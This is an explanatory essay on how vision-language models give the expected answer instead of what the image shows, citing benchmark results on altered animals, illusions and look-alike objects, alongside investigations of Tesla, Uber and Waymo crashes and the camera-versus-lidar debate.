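Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows a dog with five legs. A blurred picture might be 500 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds are then about 20 to 1 in favour of four legs, so "four" is the sensible answer. A sharp picture that shows all five legs might be a million times as likely if the dog has five, which makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of five. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but a good one should give roughly the same answers.

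### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues tested models on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and altered logos, flags and game boards in similar ways. People checked the pictures and rejected unclear ones. The tests also included optical illusions and grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

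They tested five leading models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. The table shows their average accuracy on the main test.

| Subject | Typical change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Logos | One extra stripe or circle | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
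| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half the pictures altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

Overall accuracy averaged 17%, and about 76% of the answers were the wrong answer Vo and colleagues had predicted. The average is slightly inflated because the illusion questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%. Without those questions, it falls to 11%.

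Expectations don't explain every error. Logos on cars were often small, and counting the lines on a Go board is tedious. People working against a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. The animals are the clearest evidence that expectations cause errors, since they have few legs and the extra one is in plain view. Models also did badly when asked directly whether, for example, an animal in a picture had four legs. They answered correctly for about 25% of the altered pictures, which is worse than guessing.

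Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. In a separate comparison, giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming raised its score from 23.2% to 25.1%, but it used them on only 30% of the questions. Removing or replacing the background helped much more, raising the five models' average to 38%.

Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the vision encoders' output to count legs with 95% accuracy. The encoder was therefore probably not the main obstacle, since its output contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect. In two model families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger versions tended to do worse than the smaller ones, giving the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often.

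### Results from 2026

The 17% figure is now out of date. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 128 questions from the same benchmark to test a method for improving models. Qwen3.8-27B got 74.7% right before any improvement, while Claude Haiku 5.5 got 62.8% and GPT-6 Luna 50.8%. The mix of questions may differ from the original test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects real progress.

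Size is unlikely to be the main reason for this progress. Qwen3.8-27B has only 27 billion weights, and neither of the other two is its developer's strongest model. Zhang and colleagues then raised Qwen's score to 91.1% without making it larger, by changing some weights so that it processed images in finer detail and followed a counting procedure. Finer detail alone raised the score only to 78.4%. They developed these changes partly on other questions from the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other tests.

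A test with new pictures was less encouraging. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with multiple-choice questions on 554 pairs of pictures made for the study. Each pair had a normal version and one with the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model chose the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 47.5%.

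People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although each picture appeared for only a few seconds. These scores come from the majority answer of 25 people per picture, so an individual would probably do slightly worse.

Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, though Gemma-3 was an exception. A model's family could matter more than its size. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, scored 64.6% on altered pictures, well above Sonnet 5, which is presumably larger.

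Alzahrani and colleagues also warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what was there, but this raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. The small gain suggests that the models often answered without counting carefully. If they had counted five legs on a dog and sensibly doubted the result, the warning should have helped more. By Bayes' rule, it should make a five-legged dog far more plausible, and a clear picture should then be enough evidence to accept the count. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised accuracy by only 3.8 points.

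Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of pictures with a part added. This may matter for staged scenes, because a cardboard tree differs from a real one mostly in what it lacks, such as depth and roots.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar problem in two earlier models. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original pictures and 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Showing the original beside the altered picture helped many models, but only partly.

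Worked examples can do more than a warning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 pictures with correct answers into the prompt before asking about a new one. They describe the effect as a shift between ways of answering:

$$p(A \mid I, Q, D) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid I, Q, s)\; p(s \mid I, Q, D),$$

where $A$ is the answer, $I$ the picture, $Q$ the question and $D$ the examples. Each $s$ is a way of answering, such as recalling how many legs a peacock has or counting the legs in the picture. If the examples make counting more likely, accuracy should rise mainly on altered pictures.

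Labelled examples helped the larger models most. They raised accuracy on altered pictures by 27.2 points for Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights and by 15.1 points for the version with 32 billion, while accuracy on normal pictures barely changed. The smallest versions gained less, and shuffling the labels made little difference to them, so they were probably not learning much from the examples. Larger models therefore made better use of the examples, but they still needed them.

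Vo and colleagues found that examples of five-legged animals didn't help, and some models responded that the examples might not be valid. The two groups tested different models, and Wang and colleagues balanced the answers and mixed normal pictures with altered ones where possible. This may explain why their results differed.

Such a mixture leads the model to treat odd pictures as common, which they are in the test but not on a road. In the counting task, the two larger models became 6 to 7 points less accurate on normal pictures. A car that treats odd scenes as common could have the same problem as one with an oversensitive check for unfamiliar scenes.

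### Illusions and pictures that resemble them

Models can also report an illusion where there is none. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew pictures that resemble ten well-known illusions but lack the trick. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. In Ullman's version, the circles really were different sizes. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini misclassified most of these pictures as illusions. When Ullman began the question by calling the picture a visual illusion, the models got nearly all of the pictures wrong.

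*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a research review, reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL-7B had an error rate of about 50% in a later test, and attributes the improvement to larger models and better training. But Ullman also tested GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-VL-7B is small, so the improvement may be due more to the choice of pictures than to model size.

*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) found that models still overwhelmingly reported illusions in altered pictures. Wang and Wang gave a model tools for drawing lines, cropping, comparing regions and separating colours, and told it which to use for each type of question. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) processed the pictures to weaken each type of illusion, then took the majority of five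 answers from Claude Opus 4.6. This method scored 90.5% on 630 pictures.

Both methods depend on knowing what kinds of trick to expect. A car approaching a painted wall gets no such hint.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions. Some questions asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer. Others asked which line looks longer, and some of these stated the correct answer first. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the illusion suggests.

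| Model | Asked for the physical fact | Told the truth, then asked how it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, minimal reasoning | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5, more reasoning allowed | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5, minimal reasoning | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5, more reasoning allowed | 0.6% | 87% |

A robot needs the physical facts, and Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked about them. The answers about appearance aren't really mistakes, because the lines still look unequal to people who have measured them.

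To check whether the models were responding to the picture or reciting a famous answer, Watanabe reversed the surrounding shapes so that some illusions favoured the other side. He then calculated

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusion}}}{n_{\text{illusion}} + n_{\text{other}}},$$

the share of answers naming a side that named the one favoured by the illusion. A model that always said "top" would score 0.5. Sonnet scored 0.85 with more reasoning allowed, even after learning the correct answer, so its answers did depend on the picture.

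For several other figures, however, the models seem to have relied on recognition. In the Kanizsa figure, discs with wedges cut out suggest a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the cuts outwards, which removes the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. He tested only two models, both from Anthropic, and didn't test people on these drawings.

### Toys, statues and a bottle on a screen

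Props, unlike drawings of illusions, require a model to tell an object from a likeness of it. For *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) collected about 500 pictures of real objects and 700 of look-alikes, including toys, statues, drawings and things that resemble an object by chance. They tested CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture matches a text. With the best pair of descriptions, one for a real object and one for a look-alike, CLIP was right 81% of the time. Calling every picture a look-alike would have been right about 58% of the time.

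Cohen and colleagues then looked for the difference in CLIP's internal features. For each kind of object $k$, they subtracted the average features of the real examples from those of the look-alikes:

$$d_k = \bar{e}_{\text{look-alike},k} - \bar{e}_{\text{real},k}.$$

They averaged these differences over every kind of object except the one they were testing, so the average used in the test on dogs, for example, did not include dogs. Using this average alone raised accuracy to 88%, and combining it with a description raised it to about 95%.

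CLIP's features therefore contained a fairly general difference between real things and likenesses, but its ordinary matching used that difference poorly. The difference might partly reflect how people photograph toys and statues rather than what these objects are. Most of the look-alikes weren't meant to deceive anyone, so a realistic cutout could be much harder to tell from the real thing.

In an experiment closer to a staged scene, *PointVLA* (2025) tested models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers replaced a bottle of laundry detergent with a picture of it on a screen. Two models that relied on ordinary images, OpenVLA and DexVLA, tried to pick up the pictured bottle, and DexVLA kept trying after it failed. PointVLA, which also received 3D measurements, did not reach for it. Its advantage came from depth information rather than greater size.

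### What fools people

People and models share some illusions but not others. The table compares typical responses.

| Picture | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lines with arrowheads pointing in or out | One line looks longer | Sonnet 5.5 describes the same effect but gives the correct fact when asked |
| Two identical curved shapes, one above the other | One looks larger | Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 show no reliable effect |
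| Kanizsa discs with the cuts facing outwards | No triangle appears | Both report a triangle |
| Changes to pixels too small to notice | No effect | Some models change their description, for example from bears to sheep |
| Animal with an extra leg | Usually count correctly | Often give the normal number |

People and models may share illusions because both rely on assumptions that usually work. In the checker shadow illusion, two squares reflect the same amount of light, but people see one as paler because it appears to lie in shadow. That would be correct in a real scene. Yang and colleagues report that some networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs also respond to illusions of brightness and size. They suggest that networks and brains find similar shortcuts because both must extract useful information from limited input. Vision-language models are weaker evidence for this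 because they could have learned from text how people describe the illusions.

A painted road can also fool a model because the model relies on assumptions that usually work. A larger model will probably still rely on them, but it may learn to detect shadows or edges that don't fit.

Distant fakes fool people too. A person with good eyesight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across, which is 3 centimetres at 100 metres and 3 millimetres at 10 metres. Someone who has doubts will usually look again, move to one side or walk closer.

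A larger model can't recover details that a distant photograph didn't record. It may use the surroundings to make a better guess, since a tree in a motorway lane is more likely to be a prop than one in a wood. It could also request another view or a distance measurement when an object seems out of place. Miscounting legs is a different kind of failure, because the legs are visible in the picture. Such errors have already become less common, and larger models with better training will probably reduce them further.

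## What accidents on the road show

When a vision-language model miscounts clearly visible legs, the evidence is in the image but the model doesn't use it. Crash investigators can look for the same kind of failure in automated cars, which usually record what their sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and when the brakes came on. These records can show whether the sensors missed an object, or whether the software misidentified it or wrongly predicted where it would go. The three crashes below all involved unusual but genuine scenes, so they aren't evidence about fakes.

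### A trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S running Autopilot. The car hit the lorry's trailer at 74 mph and went under it. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the car's driver died. According to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's data contained no sign that its software had identified the lorry. The car did not brake or warn the driver.

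Tesla initially said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Nobody can check this against the camera's images, because the ones investigators recovered came from an earlier event. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem.

The better-documented explanation is that Tesla and its suppliers hadn't built the system for this scene. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA's investigation report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), found that the camera's software relied on a large collection of pictures of the backs of vehicles. The side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar system looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and automatic braking required the camera and radar to agree. That requirement reduces false alarms but increases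 misses, and it meant the radar could not make up for a failure by the camera. Autopilot could also brake for objects that the camera had detected but couldn't classify, but only if the radar detected them too.

Engineers already knew about this weakness. A 2011 government-sponsored project had found that braking systems usually recognised crossing vehicles very late or not at all. After the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Tesla and a 2015 Mercedes on a track. The cars avoided most collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed said its systems could brake for crossing traffic.

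There was enough time to react. NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds before the collision. With a half-second delay and the same braking rate as in the painted-wall example, a car at 74 mph needs about 95 metres to stop, so it would need to react about 2.9 seconds before reaching the lorry.

NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it linked to Autopilot's design. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let him use it on other roads. NHTSA found no defect, because the system required an attentive driver. In March 2019, another partially automated Tesla collided with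 a lorry at an intersection in Delray Beach, Florida, killing one person, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

### A pedestrian with changing labels

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes how a test SUV from Uber's self-driving division struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She died at the scene. The SUV had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its sensors detected her, and its system recorded no sensor failures.

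The table summarises the second-by-second record in NTSB's full report. The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Will continue along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions above |
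| 2.6 | Bicycle | Will stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Will continue along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the SUV's lane, so the SUV plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path, but the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the SUV begins a gradual slowdown |

At this speed, with the same assumptions about braking, the SUV had to react about 1.9 seconds before impact to stop in time. The radar had detected the woman 3.7 seconds earlier than that.

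The software failed to use those seconds because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label. A simple prediction of where something will be $\tau$ seconds from now needs two positions, measured $\Delta$ seconds apart:

$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + \tau\,\frac{x(t)-x(t-\Delta)}{\Delta}.$$

Without the earlier position $x(t-\Delta)$, the software often assumed that the object would stay at $x(t)$. If the woman was walking at 1.4 metres per second, she was about 6 metres to the left of the impact point when the label changed, 4.2 seconds before the crash. Her movement since the first detection would have shown that she was heading into the SUV's path, but the software discarded her earlier positions when it changed the label.

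The software also had a label for unfamiliar objects, "other", but it treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. A check for unfamiliar scenes would have added little, because the system had already labelled the object as unknown and still carried on.

Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Yet the software didn't assign these pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled this woman as one.

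When the software finally recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator received no alert during that second. Afterwards the software only slowed the SUV gradually, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. The SUV was doing 39 mph just before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, or about 27 mph if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act.

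Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and removed the braking delay. In a simulation of the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This supports the view that the software was at fault, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a scene it had already studied closely.

The operator was supposed to catch such errors. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one some months earlier.

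### A pickup facing backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards. The pickup lay across a turn lane and a traffic lane, according to Tech Brew (2024). A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup, and then a second Waymo did too. CDLLife's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same towed* (2024) quotes Waymo describing the towing as improper. Neither car had passengers, and the collisions caused only minor damage.

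Waymo (2024) attributed both collisions to the persistent mismatch between the directions of the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's movement. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and the software was evidently tracking the pickup when it made this error.

Software can often predict a vehicle's path from the direction it faces, since vehicles mostly drive forwards. Towing breaks that link. If a vehicle moves at speed $v$ while its body points at an angle $\varphi$ to its real direction of travel, a prediction based on its body is wrong sideways by

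$$e = v\,t\,\sin\varphi$$

after $t$ seconds. At 10 metres per second and 20 degrees, the error after two seconds is almost 7 metres, or nearly two lanes. Waymo hasn't published its prediction method, so this illustrates how such an error could arise rather than reconstructing the crash.

As the second collision illustrates, when one car fails, another running the same software will probably fail in the same situation, whereas a second human driver might not. Shared software also makes repairs quick. Waymo began updating its fleet on 20 December, nine days after the crashes, and filed a voluntary recall in February 2024. Most of this account comes from Waymo, though, and it includes no second-by-second record like the one from Tempe.

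### Cameras alone or several sensors

All three systems had other sensors besides cameras and still crashed, so extra sensors don't prevent every crash. They may still prevent some, but accident reports can't show how often, because there is no crash to investigate when a lidar prevents one.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras for driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. In 2025 he argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe, because when their readings conflict with the cameras', it is unclear which the car should use. Tesla also points out that people drive mainly by sight and that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car it sells, which gives it a very large supply of training data.

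Waymo argues that cameras, lidar and radar have different strengths, so one can compensate for another at night or in bad weather. The system it presented in 2024 had 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Mobileye, which supplied the camera chip in the Florida Tesla, has proposed separating the sensors more strictly, so that one subsystem can drive using cameras alone and another using only radar and lidar. All three companies sell or operate the designs they defend.

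Tesla's worry about sensors disagreeing is reasonable, as the braking delay in Tempe shows. Uber's software had more sensors than Tesla's and still couldn't consistently identify what they had detected. But removing radar resolves disagreements only by making the software always rely on the cameras. Software can always ignore an extra sensor, so adding one never reduces the available information. In practice, software may still perform worse with one because developers have limited data, computing power and time. Tesla's argument is therefore about how well engineers can combine sensors, and it doesn't show that lidar provides no useful information.

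In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested 36 car models in hazardous situations on closed roads, including six situations on a motorway. Two Teslas did best on the motorway, each passing five of the six, ahead of several rivals with lidar. This is good evidence that lidar doesn't guarantee a better driving system. However, the cars differed in more than lidar, as Rober's two cars did, and six situations are very few. If the situations were independent, a car with a 60% chance of passing each one would pass at least five about 23% of the time.

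### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The strongest official evidence against relying on cameras comes from crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) on 17 October 2024, after four such crashes. Drivers have to supervise FSD, as they do Autopilot. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the regulator had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal.

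NHTSA found that glare and material in the air could seriously impair the cameras. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either didn't detect that visibility had worsened or didn't alert the driver until just before the collision. NHTSA also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The investigation has narrowed since it opened. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. The 2026 document describes it as a failure to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver. Tesla could in principle fix that without adding a sensor, by detecting impaired cameras more reliably and warning the driver earlier. A camera-only car would then be safer, but it still couldn't drive itself through thick dust.

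Tesla started work on an update to this check in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla deployed it or which cars had received it.

Tesla also says that it has solved the problem of glare with "direct photon counting", which seems to mean using the camera chip's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could help if ordinary processing discards faint detail. It can't help if the chip itself is overloaded. A cell that can record at most $N$ units of light reports

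$$r = \min(n, N)$$

when $n$ units arrive. If the sun pushes both the sky and a white lorry above $N$, their readings are identical, and no software can separate them. A chip with a larger range, a lens shade or a second exposure might prevent the overload. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, but NHTSA did not test whether either would have prevented these crashes.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation involves about 3.2 million cars and that such an upgrade typically comes before a recall. Transport Topics says only that the upgrade could provide the basis for one. Neither the upgrade nor the nine crashes establish that the cars have a defect.

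### Barriers, school buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo's more recent problems also suggest that detecting an object is only part of the task. In May 2025, it recalled about 1,200 cars because their software could cause them to hit gates, chains and similar barriers. A thin chain may return few laser pulses, so sensing could have contributed, but this is a less likely explanation for gates, which are much larger. Waymo had already fixed the software when it announced the recall.

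Later that year, Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US drivers generally have to stop when a bus extends its stop sign and flashes its lights. A car can't determine what those signals require from distance measurements. Waymo issued another software recall in December 2025. Austin's school district reported further violations after an earlier update, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

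In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that some cars waited too long and blocked traffic. Stopping to get help from a person is the usual safe response, and it works for one car, but a single event can leave a whole fleet needing help at the same time, and there may not be enough staff to respond.

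### Why crash rates don't settle the question

Fleets with lidar and fleets without it drive in very different conditions, so comparing their overall crashes per mile can be misleading. The table illustrates this with invented rates.

| | Camera-only fleet | Multi-sensor fleet |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 10 million | 90 million |
| City crashes per million miles | 6 | 4 |
| Motorway miles | 90 million | 10 million |
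| Motorway crashes per million miles | 1 | 0.8 |
| All crashes | 150 | 368 |
| Overall crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 3.7 |

The multi-sensor fleet is safer on both kinds of road, yet its overall accident rate is more than twice as high because it mostly drives in cities. Researchers can compare city miles with city miles, but they also have to account for speed, weather, time of day and how difficult the streets are. Waymo's cars mostly work in areas the company has mapped in detail, while Tesla's customers can use FSD much more widely.

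Human supervision makes it even harder to compare Tesla's crash rate directly with Waymo's. When a Tesla driver grabs the wheel in time, the software's mistake doesn't appear in the crash count. If drivers prevent 95% of the crashes that the software would otherwise cause, the software alone would crash at 20 times the recorded rate. A driverless Waymo's crash rate includes crashes that a human driver might have prevented.

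The crash counts are incomplete. US rules require companies to report many minor crashes of driverless cars, but only more serious ones for systems that a driver supervises. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes some crashes in poor visibility may have gone unreported as a result.

Mileage data can be just as unreliable. NHTSA's investigation of the Florida crash found that Teslas had almost 40% fewer crashes per mile after they received Autopilot's steering feature. In 2019, Quality Control Systems, an independent analyst, reported that many of the cars lacked complete mileage records from before the installation. Counting the crashes from that period but leaving out some of the miles makes the earlier crash rate look too high. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate rose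 after installation. These cars may not have been typical, so the data didn't support a firm conclusion either way.

NTSB had already recommended in its report on the crash that NHTSA set a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with automation on. These figures would make fleets easier to compare, but readers could still learn little from them about strange scenes. If such scenes cause 1% of a fleet's crashes, a sensor that prevents half of those crashes lowers the total by only 0.5%, which random variation could easily hide.

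A company with a multi-sensor fleet could address the sensor question more directly by training two versions of its software, one with lidar and one without, and running both on the same recorded drives through unusual scenes. The roads, speeds and weather would be identical. The test couldn't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision, but it could show whether each version detected the obstacle and how many seconds before the car reached it.
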